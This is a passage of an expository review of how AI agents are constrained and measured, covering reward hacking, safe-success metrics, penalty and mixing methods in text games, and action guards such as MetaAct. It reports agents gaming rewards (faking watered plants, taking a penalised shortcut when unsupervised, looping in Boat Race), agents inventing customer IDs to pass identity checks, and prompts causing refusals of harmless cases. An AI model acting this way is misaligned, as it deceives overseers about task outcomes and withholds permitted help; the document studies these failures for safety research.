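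Even then, the reward may not measure what the designer wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017. Some of the puzzles, like the plugin scenario, pair the observed reward with a hidden one.

In Absent Supervisor, the short route crosses a tile that carries a penalty, but the observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 in observed reward and 13.4 in hidden reward. In Tomato Watering, the agent can use a bucket to make every plant look watered. The same model averaged 13.3 in observed reward and 3.4 in hidden reward there.

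If steering kept an agent off the short route when the supervisor was absent, it would lower the observed reward and raise the hidden reward.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the observed reward, which created a gap between observed and hidden reward. In Boat Race, the agent gets points for stepping onto arrow tiles, but the designer wants it to complete laps. The larger trained models went back and forth over one arrow, earning about 22 in observed reward and nearly 0 in hidden reward.

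A high hidden reward does not prove obedience either. In Safe Interruptibility, the agent should not try to avoid a tile that may switch it off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 41.3 in hidden reward because it mistook the tile for something to collect and walked into it.

The prompts deliberately left out the goal and the safety rules, so these results reflect flawed rewards more than disobedience. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0. Another model scored 48.4 without that instruction.

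Text adventures can reward violations. Hendrycks and colleagues labeled as immoral 17.2% of the actions that earned points along routes written by human experts.

### Success and violations in the same episode

Suppose an agent succeeds in 50% of episodes and commits a violation in 30%. It is tempting to conclude that it succeeds safely in about 35%, but that assumes success and violations are independent. In general, if s is the success rate and v is the episode-level violation rate,

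max(0, s − v) ≤ safe success rate ≤ min(s, 1 − v)

so the safe success rate can be anywhere from 20% to 50%. The table shows both extremes, in numbers of episodes out of 100, along with an idle agent that does nothing:

| Outcome | Violations only in successes | Violations only in failures | Idle agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, no violation | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Success with violation | 30 | 0 | 0 |
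| Failure, no violation | 50 | 20 | 100 |
| Failure with violation | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The first two agents have identical averages, but a constraint would probably affect them very differently. The first may depend on violations for 30 of its 50 successes, so obeying the rule could greatly reduce its reward. The second never succeeds by breaking the rule, and steering might even increase its reward if the violations cause its failures.

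Agents can violate a constraint and complete the task, or violate it and still fail. Sah and colleagues found that in most of their settings, under 5% of episodes ended in safe success, and that many of the unsafe successes came from agents making up customer IDs to get past an identity check. Zhang and colleagues gave agents harmful requests with and without a set of ordinary how-to instructions. In 50 cases, adding the instructions turned a run without violations into one with violations. The agent still failed to achieve the harmful goal in 24 of those cases, so an evaluator who looked only at completed harmful tasks would have missed them.

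An agent that does nothing scores zero on both success and violations. It looks perfect if only violations are counted, but it gives up all the reward the unsteered agent would have earned. Chua and colleagues report a similar agent, built on a small language model, that never entered a danger zone but reached the goal in only 20% of episodes. The same model with a hand-written constraint reached the goal in 90%, with 0.08 violations per episode before they added a second danger zone. The spread across their ten trials suggests that two of the zero-violation agents always reached the goal and the other eight never did. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergencies, makes such failures visible by reporting the share of episodes that were safe but incomplete.

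Even the four-way table doesn't show how each task's outcome changed when steering was switched on. Suppose the unsteered agent has 30 safe and 20 unsafe successes in 100 tasks, and the steered agent has 42 successes, all safe. Perhaps 12 of the unsafe successes became safe and 8 became failures. Then the agent lost successes only on tasks where it had been breaking the rule, as we would expect if obeying the rule itself reduced reward. Or perhaps all 20 unsafe successes became safe, and 8 safe successes became failures. In that case the steering is probably at fault, and may have blocked harmless actions. The averages and four-way tables are the same in both cases, so the experimenter has to match episodes task by task. Agents also vary from run to run, so some tasks will change category by chance.

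### What the combined measures hide

Many benchmarks condense the four-way table into its first row. The safe success rate is

safe success rate = Σ sₑ(1 − vₑ) / N

where sₑ is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. *World of Workflows* (2026) calls this the task success rate under constraint, and Levy and colleagues call it completion under policy. An idle agent scores zero, and so does one that breaks a rule every time.

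However, the safe success rate doesn't measure how much reward an agent loses by obeying constraints. Suppose an unsteered agent succeeds in 80% of episodes but safely in only 20%, and steering eliminates violations but cuts success to 40%. The safe success rate doubles while overall success halves. The measure also gives every failed episode a zero, whether or not the agent caused harm. *RT-Safe* (2026), a benchmark for real-time navigation, also counts collisions and traffic violations per episode, including failed episodes.

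Levy and colleagues' three agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average, and 15.0% without a violation, so about 38% of completed tasks involved a violation. The two figures were much closer for an agent called WebVoyager, at 12.8% and 10.3%. Levy and colleagues attribute this to its seldom reaching the states where the policies apply, so the small gap may not mean that it was more careful. Under their partial version of the measure, an agent earns credit if it meets at least one of a task's success checks without a violation. This captures some progress on unfinished tasks, but an agent can earn the credit before it faces a difficult rule.

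*SafeMind* reports a safety rate and a success rate, but for two of its four types of task it measures safety on hazardous samples and success on harmless ones. A high success rate on those tasks shows that the agent still works when there is no danger, but not how often it finishes a task despite a hazard. For tasks that pair a safe instruction with a dangerous scene, *SafeMind* adds an effectiveness rate, the share of hazardous cases in which the agent both avoids the hazard and does what it was told. The ReAct agent was safe in 42.2% of these cases but effective in only 20.2%. Plan-and-Act was slightly less safe, at 40.3%, but more effective, at 26.1%. The effectiveness rate is a safe success rate for hazardous tasks, so it too doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure.

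Hendrycks and colleagues divide harm by progress. Their Relative Immorality is Immorality divided by Percent Completion, or the amount of harm for each percent of the game. They report these averages for a human expert and two unsteered agents:

| Player | Immorality | Percent Completion | Relative Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100.0 | 0.14 |
| CALM, a trained agent | 3.13 | 3.68 | 0.85 |
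| Random agent | 2.75 | 0.88 | 3.12 |

The ratio adjusts for how far a player gets, since a player who gets further has more occasions to do harm, some of them unavoidable. Idling doesn't improve the ratio, because an agent that does nothing in half of its episodes halves both its harm and its progress.

However, the ratio doesn't show the total amount of harm. The expert does over four times as much harm per episode as CALM, yet its ratio is six times better. An agent that does twice the harm while making twice the progress also gets the same ratio, which few people would accept if the harm were murder. The ratio is misleading when progress is close to zero and undefined when progress is zero. In the game Starcross, CALM had an Immorality of 10.76 and a Percent Completion of −0.09, which would give a Relative Immorality of about −120.

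### A curve instead of a point

All of these measures describe an agent at one steering strength, which the experimenter chooses. Suppose one method gives 70% success with violations in 10% of episodes, and another gives 62% success with violations in 5%. Neither is better on both measures. But if the first method still gives 66% success when the experimenter raises its strength until violations fall to 5%, it is the better method at that violation rate. To make this comparison, the experimenter can run each method at several strengths and plot reward against violations. The curve also shows where further cuts in violations start to reduce reward sharply. Cutting violations from 30% to 10% might lower success by one percentage point, while cutting them from 10% to 5% might lower it by fifteen.

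The plot should include a trivial baseline that leaves the agent idle in a random fraction of episodes. Idling it in half of them halves both its violations and its reward on average, and varying the fraction traces a straight line from the unsteered agent down to zero on both axes. A steering method that lands on this line does no better than switching the agent off some of the time.

Hendrycks and colleagues drew a related curve by cutting episodes off after different numbers of actions. CALM's progress slows during an episode while its harm grows steadily, so stopping early reduces harm more than progress and is harder to beat than the coin. At every cut-off, their main steered agent did less harm than early stopping alone would explain. But they varied the episode length and kept the steering strength fixed, at a level that effectively banned any action their classifier flagged. The curve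 therefore can't show whether weaker steering would have kept more of the reward.

Experimenters should choose the final strength on different tasks from those they use to report the result. Otherwise they are likely to pick a setting that did well by chance, and the loss of reward will look smaller than it is.

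## Reweighting an agent's choices as it acts

Policy shaping, the method behind Al Nahian and colleagues' GG-shaped agent, uses a second judgement of each command to adjust an agent's preferences when it chooses. Its effect on score differed widely between two larger experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues steered agents in 25 adventure games, and scores fell by about 1%. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, report a loss of almost half when the second judgement counted as much as the agent's own preferences.

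### Subtracting a penalty

Hendrycks and colleagues started from CALM, in which a small language model proposes commands and a DRRN gives each one a Q-value. CALM then picks a command at random, with these probabilities:

P(a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

The sum runs over every proposed command b, so a higher Q-value makes a command more likely but never certain. To steer the agent, they replaced each Q-value with

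Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

Here f(a) is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how immoral the command is. The term 1[f(a) > τ] is 1 if the estimate exceeds the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. In this formula γ is the size of the penalty, not a discount factor.

Suppose the agent is in a stranger's house and has three commands to choose from. The Q-values and estimates below are invented, and τ is 0.39, the threshold in the original experiments:

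| | take lantern | open door | go north |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Estimated immorality f(a) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Probability without steering | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| Probability with γ = 2 | 14% | 63% | 23% |
| Probability with γ = 10 | under 0.01% | 73% | 27% |

Only the lantern is above the threshold. A penalty of 2 makes the agent take it less often, and with a penalty of 10, the value Hendrycks and colleagues used, the agent almost never takes it. The penalty doesn't change the Q-values of the door or going north, so the agent still prefers the door to going north by the same ratio. The average Q-value of its choice falls from 1.65 to 1.23, so it loses about 0.42 in expected reward at this step.

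If all three commands were above the threshold, the penalty would lower every Q-value equally and the probabilities would return to 55%, 33% and 12%. So even a huge penalty can't prevent a violation when the language model proposes only violating commands.

The penalty also depends only on the immediate action, as Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024) point out in *Ethics in Action*. An agent that refuses a minor violation may be left with mostly worse options, whereas one that accepts it might do less harm overall and earn more reward. They also found that results depended on the size of the penalty. In the three games they compared, changing it from 5 to 10 affected immorality more than the same change did in their own agent, which adjusts its penalty during training.

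### Twenty-five adventure games

The games in Jiminy Cricket come from Infocom, a company that made text adventures in the 1980s. Annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking where something morally significant happens. When the agent triggers one of the marked lines, the game reports a violation and its severity.

Hendrycks and colleagues started the agents at five points in each game, for a total of 125 experiments per method: the beginning, and 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way along an expert's route. Each agent trained for up to 15,000 steps, with at most 100 actions per episode, and the steering was on throughout training.

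Their classifier was a language model trained on everyday moral judgements. They set its threshold so that it flagged 10% of the harmless commands along the expert routes. For comparison, they also gave some agents perfect labels, taken from the games' own annotations:

| Steering | Immorality | Percent Completion |
|---|---|---|
| None (CALM) | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Threshold penalty | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Threshold penalty, perfect labels | 0.13 | 3.52 |
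| Proportional penalty | 2.42 | 3.08 |
| Lower reward during training | 2.15 | 3.68 |
| Lower reward during training, perfect labels | 1.26 | 3.64 |

The threshold penalty cut immorality by 39% and completion by only 0.04 percentage points. Hendrycks and colleagues write that immorality fell by 64% and was lower in 23 games, but their tables show 39% and 22 games. The unsteered figure is about 65% higher than the steered one, so they may have divided by the steered figure instead of the unsteered one. In Cutthroats, Seastalker and Zork II, the steered agent did more harm than the unsteered one.

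Completion fell by only 0.04 points on average, but it changed much more in some games. It rose in 13 games, fell in 11 and stayed the same in one. It doubled in Enchanter, from 1.79% to 3.57%, and fell by almost half in Sherlock, from 4.40% to 2.30%. With this much variation between games, the true average loss could easily be several times larger than 0.04 points, or there could be an average gain.

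The agents also had very little performance to lose. The unsteered agent completed under 4% of the games and a random agent completed 0.88%, so even steering that made every choice random would have lowered completion by only 2.8 percentage points. Starting later in the games exposed the agents to later scenes, but they earned only about 2% to 5% of the points still available from each of the five starting points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much reward an agent that can finish these games would lose by obeying constraints.

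Results from Zork I suggest that a poor classifier can hide how much obeying constraints lowers completion. Shi (2025) points out in *Towards Capable and Ethical Text-based Game Agents* that the player has to steal a lantern to get to the next location. With perfect labels, immorality in Zork I fell from 4.84 to 0.06, but completion also fell, from 5.32% to 2.57%. With the classifier, completion rose to 6.49%, but immorality only fell to 4.32. The classifier reads only the command, in a sentence like "I take lantern", so it can't tell whose lantern it is. It probably let the agent keep committing some of the violations that earn points. Perfect labels don't always lower completion, though, and in Zork III they raised it from 12.19% to 15.47%.

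The proportional penalty in the table drops the threshold and subtracts γ·f(a) from every Q-value. It did worse than the threshold penalty on both measures. In the invented example, with γ = 10, the agent would go north 81% of the time and open the door 18% of the time, because the classifier's estimate f(a) is slightly higher for opening the door. Small errors in the estimates can change the agent's preferences among harmless commands. With a threshold penalty, those errors have no effect unless they push a command's estimate above the threshold.

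Lowering the reward by 0.5 for each flagged action during training preserved completion but prevented fewer violations. Hendrycks and colleagues note that this method has the advantage of letting the learner see what an action leads to before it is penalised. They also tried an agent that used a classifier to estimate how pleasant an outcome is. It completed 3.96% of the games, more than the unsteered agent, but had an immorality score of 2.44. The extra completion may be due to chance, and this classifier was worse at recognising immoral commands.

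### Better labels

If classifier errors limit steering, a better classifier should help. In *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2024) report that their agent, HuMAL, behaves better and scores higher after a small amount of human feedback. HuMAL collects its most successful episodes and picks out the commands that seem morally significant, which a person then rates. HuMAL uses the ratings to update both the classifier and the language model that proposes commands.

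Shi gives the full results for ten of the Jiminy Cricket games. With the threshold penalty, HuMAL scored 1.01 for immorality and 6.75% for completion, against 1.75 and 6.10% for the 2021 agent. Shi describes this as a 73% fall in immorality, but the fall from 1.75 to 1.01 is 42%. The comparison also favours HuMAL because it trained for 40,000 steps, whereas the older agent's figures match those published in 2021 after 15,000 steps.

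A comparison within HuMAL is more informative. When only the language model learned from the ratings, immorality was 1.63 and completion was 7.03%. When the classifier learned from them too, immorality fell to 1.01 (38% lower) and completion to 6.75% (4% lower in relative terms). Even this comparison somewhat favors the method, because the games' own annotations both replaced the human ratings and determined the immorality scores.

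People may disagree about what counts as a violation. In a smaller experiment on Zork I, four participants each trained an agent with their own ratings. They rated their own agents' immorality at 1.07 on average, while the other participants rated the same agents at 1.88. Hendrycks and colleagues had tested agreement on only 42 scenarios and found that two annotators gave exactly the same severity for 95% of them. Shi cites a later review by Ammanabrolu and colleagues in which people agreed on the exact type, target and severity only 24% of the time.

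### Mixing in a second policy

Instead of lowering Q-values, an experimenter can turn the classifier into a policy of its own and mix it with the agent's:

π(a) = (1 − α) · P_RL(a) + α · P_attribute(a)

P_RL is the probability that the reward-trained agent would choose the command. P_attribute is the probability that the classifier's policy would choose it. This probability is higher for commands that look more harmless. The steering strength α runs from 0, where only P_RL counts, to 1, where only P_attribute counts.

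In Mujtaba and colleagues' version, with a single classifier, P_attribute is proportional to (1 − f)/f, the odds that the command is harmless. For the three commands in the house, those odds are 0.67, 2.33 and 19, which gives the following probabilities:

| α | take lantern | open door | go north | Average Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 33% | 12% | 1.65 |
| 0.2 | 44% | 29% | 27% | 1.45 |
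| 0.5 | 29% | 22% | 49% | 1.15 |
| 1 | 3% | 11% | 86% | 0.65 |

At α = 0.5, the agent still takes the lantern 29% of the time, yet its average Q-value is lower than the 1.23 it had when the penalty banned the lantern. Mixing does worse than the penalty here for two reasons. First, a forbidden command always keeps at least (1 − α) of its original probability, whatever the classifier's output. Second, the classifier's policy doesn't take the task into account, so it sends the agent north because that command is rated safest. At α = 1, the agent's choices don't depend on reward at all, whereas a very large penalty still lets it pursue the best command that the classifier permits.

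A small α may avoid most of this problem. In *Stay Moral and Explore*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2023) gave the second policy a weight of 0.14 in their agent, MorAL. This policy was also more useful than a bare classifier because it had learned something about the task. It was a language model trained on the agent's own best episodes, with less weight on the immoral actions in them. Shi, Fang and colleagues report better task performance and less immoral behaviour than earlier methods.

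The results for 15 Jiminy Cricket games support that claim only in part. MorAL completed 5.83%, compared with 4.90% for the agent with the threshold penalty, and its immorality was 2.11, compared with 2.23. But MorAL trained for 50,000 steps, and here too the older agent's figures match the ones from 2021. Shi also removed MorAL's parts one at a time:

| Version of MorAL | Immorality | Percent Completion |
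|---|---|---|
| Learns from its best episodes, no moral parts | 3.62 | 7.16 |
| Also gives immoral actions less weight in learning | 2.81 | 6.78 |
| Also mixes in the second policy (full MorAL) | 2.11 | 5.83 |

MorAL's moral components cut immorality by 42% and completion by 19%, and both measures fell in all 15 games. MorAL beat the older agents because it learned the games better, and steering then removed some of that gain. This is better evidence than the 2021 result that steering lowers completion, because all three versions learned in the same way and the unsteered one had higher completion to begin with.

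### Ten games with a higher score to lose

Mujtaba and colleagues tested mixing on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The agent picks from a list of choices instead of typing commands. Each choice has labels for points, achievements, gains in power, harm to other characters' wellbeing, and 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as deception, stealing and killing.

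In one scene that Mujtaba and colleagues show, the player stands over a wounded man and can either kill him to save resources or take his water and supplies and leave him alive. The second choice is labeled as less physically harmful, but it still does harm, so an agent in that scene can reduce the harm it does but not avoid it.

In some other games, an agent can avoid violations and still earn reward. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to detect violations in the MACHIAVELLI games. In one of these, Pendragon Rising, a policy that always took the action with the fewest labelled violations committed none and earned an average reward of 250.

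Mujtaba and colleagues chose ten of the 30 test games and trained a separate DRRN agent on each for 50,000 steps. They trained one classifier for each kind of behaviour, using other games, and applied the classifiers to the agents' choices only after the agents had finished learning. Each agent then played ten episodes of its game.

They compared these agents with one that had an "artificial conscience" during training. The conscience subtracts a penalty from the Q-value of any choice that a classifier flags as harmful, so it is a version of the threshold penalty. In the table, points are a percentage of those available, and the random agent's violations count as 100:

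| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on reward alone | 29.67 | 162.05 |
| Conscience during training | 27.65 | 105.70 |
| Mixing, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 |
| Mixing, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 |
| Mixing, α = 0.8 | 13.0 | 96.4 |
| Mixing, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 |
| Fewest violations by perfect labels | 13.1 | 82.3 |
| Random | 11.98 | 100 |

Most of the reduction in violations came with little loss of score. The conscience removed 56 units of violations and lowered the score by 2 points, or 7% of the unsteered agent's score. Moving to full mixing removed another 11 units but lowered the score by almost 16 more points. At α = 1, the agent scored no better than a random one, and its total violations were only about 5% lower.

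Adding mixing to an agent that already had a conscience was an even worse tradeoff. At α = 0.2, the agent's points fell by about a third, from 27.65 to 18.3, while its violations fell by less than 2%, from 105.7 to 104.0.

The totals understate how much mixing reduced the behaviour it targeted, because each mixed agent in the table steers against one kind of behaviour and the totals average over those agents. Targeting deception reduced it from 141.8 to 78.9 at α = 0.5 and to 64.6 at α = 1. Steering against one violation could also affect others. Killing and physical harm tended to rise and fall together, but killing and deception moved in opposite directions, probably because in many scenes lying is the milder alternative to violence.

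Mujtaba and colleagues also ran the steering in reverse, which provides a useful control. At α = 0.2, agents steered *towards* violations scored 19.3 points and had 107.8 total violations, while agents steered away from violations scored 19.2 points and had 106.0. Both groups scored about a third fewer points than the unsteered agent and had far fewer violations.

At that strength, nearly all of the lost reward and most of the fall in total violations seem to come from disrupting a policy that had learned to earn points, regardless of the direction of steering. Direction mattered more for the targeted behaviour. At α = 0.8, deception was 70.6 when agents steered away from it and 158.8 when they steered towards it.

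Results also varied widely between games, which the averages don't show. For the agent trained on reward alone, the standard deviation across the ten games was about as large as the mean for most kinds of violation, and for trespassing it was much larger (325 against a mean of 197). A few games could therefore account for much of the gap between that agent and the steered ones.

### Why the two studies disagree about cost

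The results differ much less when the methods match. A threshold penalty during training cut violations by 39% in Jiminy Cricket and 35% in MACHIAVELLI, and lowered the score by about 1% and 7%, respectively. The loss of almost half the score came from mixing at α = 0.5 after training. An agent that trains under a penalty can look for other ways to earn points. When steering begins after training, the agent's Q-values are still estimates based on its unsteered behavior, so it can end up in situations it never learned to handle.

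Differences in agent strength probably explain part of the remaining gap. Before steering, the MACHIAVELLI agent was 17.7 points ahead of a random one, while the Jiminy Cricket agent was only 2.8 points ahead and so had almost no reward to lose. The same was true of a language-model agent in the MACHIAVELLI study, built on the 2023 model LLaMA 2 7B, which scored 12.8 points without moral instructions and 12.4 with them.

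Rewards also encouraged violations more strongly in MACHIAVELLI than in Jiminy Cricket. Training on reward in MACHIAVELLI raised violations 62% above the random agent's level, but CALM's immorality in Jiminy Cricket was only 14% above the random agent's. An agent that hasn't learned to earn points through violations loses little reward by avoiding them. Mujtaba and colleagues note that some MACHIAVELLI scenes require a violation to progress or to unlock an achievement.

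Classifier errors can raise or lower the measured loss of reward. When a classifier misses violations, as in Zork I, the agent keeps the points they bring. False alarms make the agent give up points without preventing any violations. Mujtaba and colleagues deliberately favoured catching violations over avoiding false alarms. Their stealing classifier caught 98% of thefts, but its reported accuracy figures imply that only about 6% of the choices it flagged were thefts.

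But these errors can't be the main reason for the low score at α = 1. The agent that used perfect labels to minimise violations scored only 13.1 points, because it also ignored reward. In Jiminy Cricket, the agent with perfect labels still used its Q-values and kept 96% of its score. Testing that design on MACHIAVELLI, using the true labels to ban choices and the Q-values to rank the rest, would give a much better estimate of how many points an agent loses just by obeying the rules.

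## Stating rules in the prompt and blocking forbidden actions

An experimenter can constrain a language-model agent by stating the rule in the prompt or by placing an action guard between the agent and the environment. An action guard is a program that checks each proposed action and blocks those that break a rule. The experimenter usually can't lower the Q-values of forbidden actions, because most language-model agents write their next command directly, without computing Q-values.

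Take the ScienceWorld rule that the agent must focus on the thermometer before the object it is going to test. If the rule is only in the prompt, the game still accepts "focus on metal pot" at the wrong moment, and at best the agent becomes less likely to type it. A guard keeps the command from reaching the game. Let A(h) be the set of actions available after a history h, and let G(h, a) be 1 if the guard allows action a and 0 otherwise. The agent can then execute only the actions in

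{ a in A(h) : G(h, a) = 1 }

A guard resembles the threshold penalty set to infinity. But when every candidate command is forbidden, the penalty cancels out and the agent breaks the rule anyway, whereas a guard blocks them all.

In their paper on MetaAct, a system that builds guards automatically, Zhao and colleagues compared stating rules in the prompt with using guards to block forbidden actions. Stating the rules had little effect on violations. Guards almost eliminated them and raised the measured reward.

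### How MetaAct builds a guard

MetaAct collects failed and successful episodes of one type of task and asks a language model for a rule that separates them. The model doesn't write any code. It picks one of six kinds of rule, such as "one action must come before another" or "don't repeat an action that had no effect", and fills in a template. For the thermometer it would look roughly like this:

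| Part of the template | Content |
|---|---|
| Kind of rule | One action must come before another |
| Earlier action | Focus on the thermometer |
| Later action | Focus on the object under test, as named in the task description |
| Message to the agent | Focus on the thermometer first |

A fixed compiler turns the template into a guard. MetaAct then replays the logged episodes and notes which actions the guard would have blocked. It accepts the guard if

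share of failed episodes with at least one blocked action ≥ 0.30

share of effective actions blocked ≤ 0.15

block rate over successful episodes alone ≤ 0.10

Effective actions are those that changed what the agent observed. MetaAct counts them in successful episodes and in failed episodes with a high enough score. It leaves out useless actions because some rules exist to block them.

Suppose the guard would have blocked a premature focus in six of the ten failed thermometer episodes in the logs (60%), and three of the 120 effective actions in the better episodes (2.5%). Both rates are acceptable, so the guard passes if it also blocks little in the successful episodes. If it fails, MetaAct shows the language model which actions the guard wrongly blocked or missed, and the model tries again, for up to three rounds. MetaAct can also merge old and new rules, and one set for the thermometer task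 grew to 17 rules.

Replay needs no new episodes, but it can't show what the agent would have done after a blocked action, so it can't measure how much reward blocking makes the agent lose.

During play, a block leaves the game unchanged, and MetaAct puts the rule's message into the agent's next prompt.

The acceptance test favours rules that raise the score, because a guard has to interfere with failed episodes and mostly leave successful ones alone. MetaAct would reject a guard that forbade actions successful episodes relied on heavily, however good the safety reasons for the rule.

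### The same rule as text and as a guard

In their main comparison, Zhao and colleagues varied only whether the agent received the lessons from failed episodes as text or as a guard. They kept the evidence from those episodes, the test tasks, the language model (DeepSeek-V4-flash) and the action budget the same.

| Environment | Steering | Episodes with a violation | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
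| ScienceWorld | None | 70% | – |
| ScienceWorld | Rule in the prompt | 70% | −0.15 |
| ScienceWorld | Guard | 0% | +10.15 |
| WebShop | None | 40% | – |
| WebShop | Rule in the prompt | 39% | +0.08 to +3.3 |
| WebShop | Guard | 1% | +8.01 |

The 70% violation rate probably describes only some of the 60 ScienceWorld test episodes. MetaAct produced an accepted guard for only 10 of the 30 task types. Each type has two test episodes, so 20 episodes had a guard, and the action counts reported with the audit also cover 20 episodes. If the audit covered only the guarded episodes, 14 of the 20 had a violation. If the guards changed nothing in the other 40, a 10-point overall gain would require an average gain of about 30 points per guarded episode. A gain that large is possible because a focus error can end an episode almost immediately.

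The tests may have understated how well the text version of the rules can work. In WebShop, the system discarded any lesson with a success rate below 50% after three uses. Because the agent succeeded only 22% of the time, this removed good lessons along with bad ones. When Zhao and colleagues kept the original lessons, the gain rose from 0.08 to 3.3 points, though the interval still included zero. In ScienceWorld, the median lesson had no recorded uses, so it is unclear how often the agent saw the lessons. But missing text can't be the whole explanation, because the ScienceWorld agent corrected itself after only 35% of blocks even when the message stated the exact rule.

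A guard both blocks the action and sends a message. Zhao and colleagues tested these separately on GPT-4.1-mini, with 60 ScienceWorld episodes per setting. The message alone raised the score by 5.65 points but left some violations. Blocking eliminated them, and blocking with the message raised the score by 8.63 points, so the message alone produced about two thirds of the combined gain. Timing seems to matter a great deal, because stating the rule in the prompt from the start lowered the same model's score by about 5 points.

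They also repeated the comparison of text and guard on three models:

| Model | Score with no rule | Change with the rule in the prompt | Change with the guard | Guard minus prompt (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 44.45 | −0.15 | +10.15 | +10.30 (1.15 to 19.83) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.72 | −5.12 | +8.63 | +13.75 (6.43 to 21.92) |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.77 | −3.87 | +1.96 | +5.83 (−0.77 to 12.93) |

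The last column makes the guard look more helpful than a comparison with no rule would, because all three models did worse with the rule in the prompt than without it, although DeepSeek-V4-flash lost only 0.15 points. Qwen3-8B gained the least from the guard, and its interval includes zero even in the last column.

MetaAct can also learn rules while it works. Over 100 consecutive WebShop episodes with GPT-4.1-mini, it started with no guards and ended with violations in 13% of episodes. The rate was 31% for an agent that learned nothing and 35% for one that learned lessons as text. MetaAct's average score rose from 48.4 in the first 20 episodes to 63.8 in the last 20, though easier tasks could explain some of that rise.

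### How far to trust the gain

The main caveat is that these rules came from task failures, so obeying them is consistent with maximizing the agent's score. Obeying them lowers the best achievable reward by little or nothing, and any gain in reward comes from fewer mistakes.

MetaAct's results don't show that an agent can obey a safety rule without losing reward when the rule blocks a high-scoring approach, as a ban on using the stove would. An experimenter could test this by giving the same agent a hand-written guard that blocks the standard solution and comparing its scores with and without the guard.

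The paper also reports inconsistent scores for MetaAct on ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V4-flash. The score is 62.1 in the main table but 54.60 in the comparison of three models, which uses the same number of episodes. The headline gain of about 10 points comes from the lower score.

MetaAct's 6.8-point lead over a hand-written set of guards in the main table appears to come from a single favourable run. It matches MetaAct's lead in the first of three repeated runs exactly, but MetaAct scored 1.4 and 3.4 points lower than the hand-written guards in the other two. In the first run, the lead came entirely from the 20 task types for which MetaAct had produced no guard. It was 10.6 points ahead on those and 0.8 points behind on the ten types where its guards were active.

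The violation rates also conflict. The headline rate is 0%, but the complete system has a rate of 16.7% in an ablation, a test that removes one component at a time. One likely explanation is that the ablation used a broader checker than the headline audit, which applied only the guard's own rules. In the ablation, the complete system scored 50.77, averaged over three runs, which is only 6.3 points above the unguarded score of 44.45 in the other comparison.

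The ablation rates may also come from a smaller sample than the reported three runs of 60 episodes. Three of the weaker versions share a violation rate of 22.9%, but no whole number of violations out of 180 episodes gives that rate. The ablation rates would fit 8, 11 and 14 violations out of 48 episodes.

### Knowing a rule and following it

Zhao and colleagues attribute the text rules' failure to a "knowing–doing gap". *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a test of agents that manage inventory, uses the term for models that hold or state correct beliefs about a task but fail to act on them.

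Agents sometimes state a rule correctly and then fail to follow it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) studied a poker-playing agent that had to estimate its odds, restate a decision rule and then choose. In 33.4% of its errors (95% interval 29.9% to 37.1%), the estimates were plausible and the rule was correct, but the decision didn't follow from them. In one such error, the rule clearly implied a raise, but the agent decided against raising because its hand had "marginal strength". Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them.

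Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured how much the form of a rule matters. Their agent runs a purchasing project in which it must carry out each step once, in a permitted order, while the user cancels steps and mentions finished ones again. With Qwen3-235B and no step-by-step reasoning, they found these success rates:

| What the agent gets | Success |
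|---|---|
| The instructions and the conversation so far | 38% |
| Also an accurate checklist of finished and blocked steps | 55% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The same instruction, plus a guard that refuses forbidden steps | 98% |

In one episode with the checklist, the agent said the step was already marked as done but repeated it anyway. Success here is defined to require obedience, so the table shows only compliance, not whether obeying the rules reduces reward. When the model reasoned before each turn, the last two methods no longer differed significantly.

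Reasoning nearly closed a similar gap in *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), which tested whether models call a tool when they need one. The paper measured the gap as the share of cases in which a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the share in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. The gap was 42.6 percentage points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 2.0 for the reasoning version.

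Rules stated in the prompt can work much better than they did for MetaAct. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden tool calls in 98.5% of episodes designed to provoke them when it had no policy, and in 14.8% when it had one. With the policy, it also rejected 8.8% of harmless cases, up from none, so a rule in the prompt can reduce task performance too. A separate trained guard cut the violations to 8.2%. A strong model would probably obey the thermometer rule more often than Zhao and colleagues' agents did, which would leave fewer violations for a guard to prevent.

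### How guards lose reward

A guard makes a false block when it stops an action that breaks no rule or that the task needs. In *StepGuard* (2026), a trained guard for tool-using agents, 43.6% of false alarms were harmless uses of sensitive tools, such as messaging tools. Another 25.7% came from suspicious situations that the agent had handled safely, and 20.8% from clumsy but harmless work that the guard flagged as a safety risk.

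MetaAct's replay test catches many bad guards in advance. On episodes that the test hadn't used, 6.5% of accepted guards blocked actions harmfully, compared with 23.1% of rejected ones. In another analysis in the paper, however, the rate for accepted guards was 18.8%. When Zhao and colleagues removed the test, the guards covered about twice as many failures, but harmful blocks appeared and the average score fell from 50.77 to 48.36.

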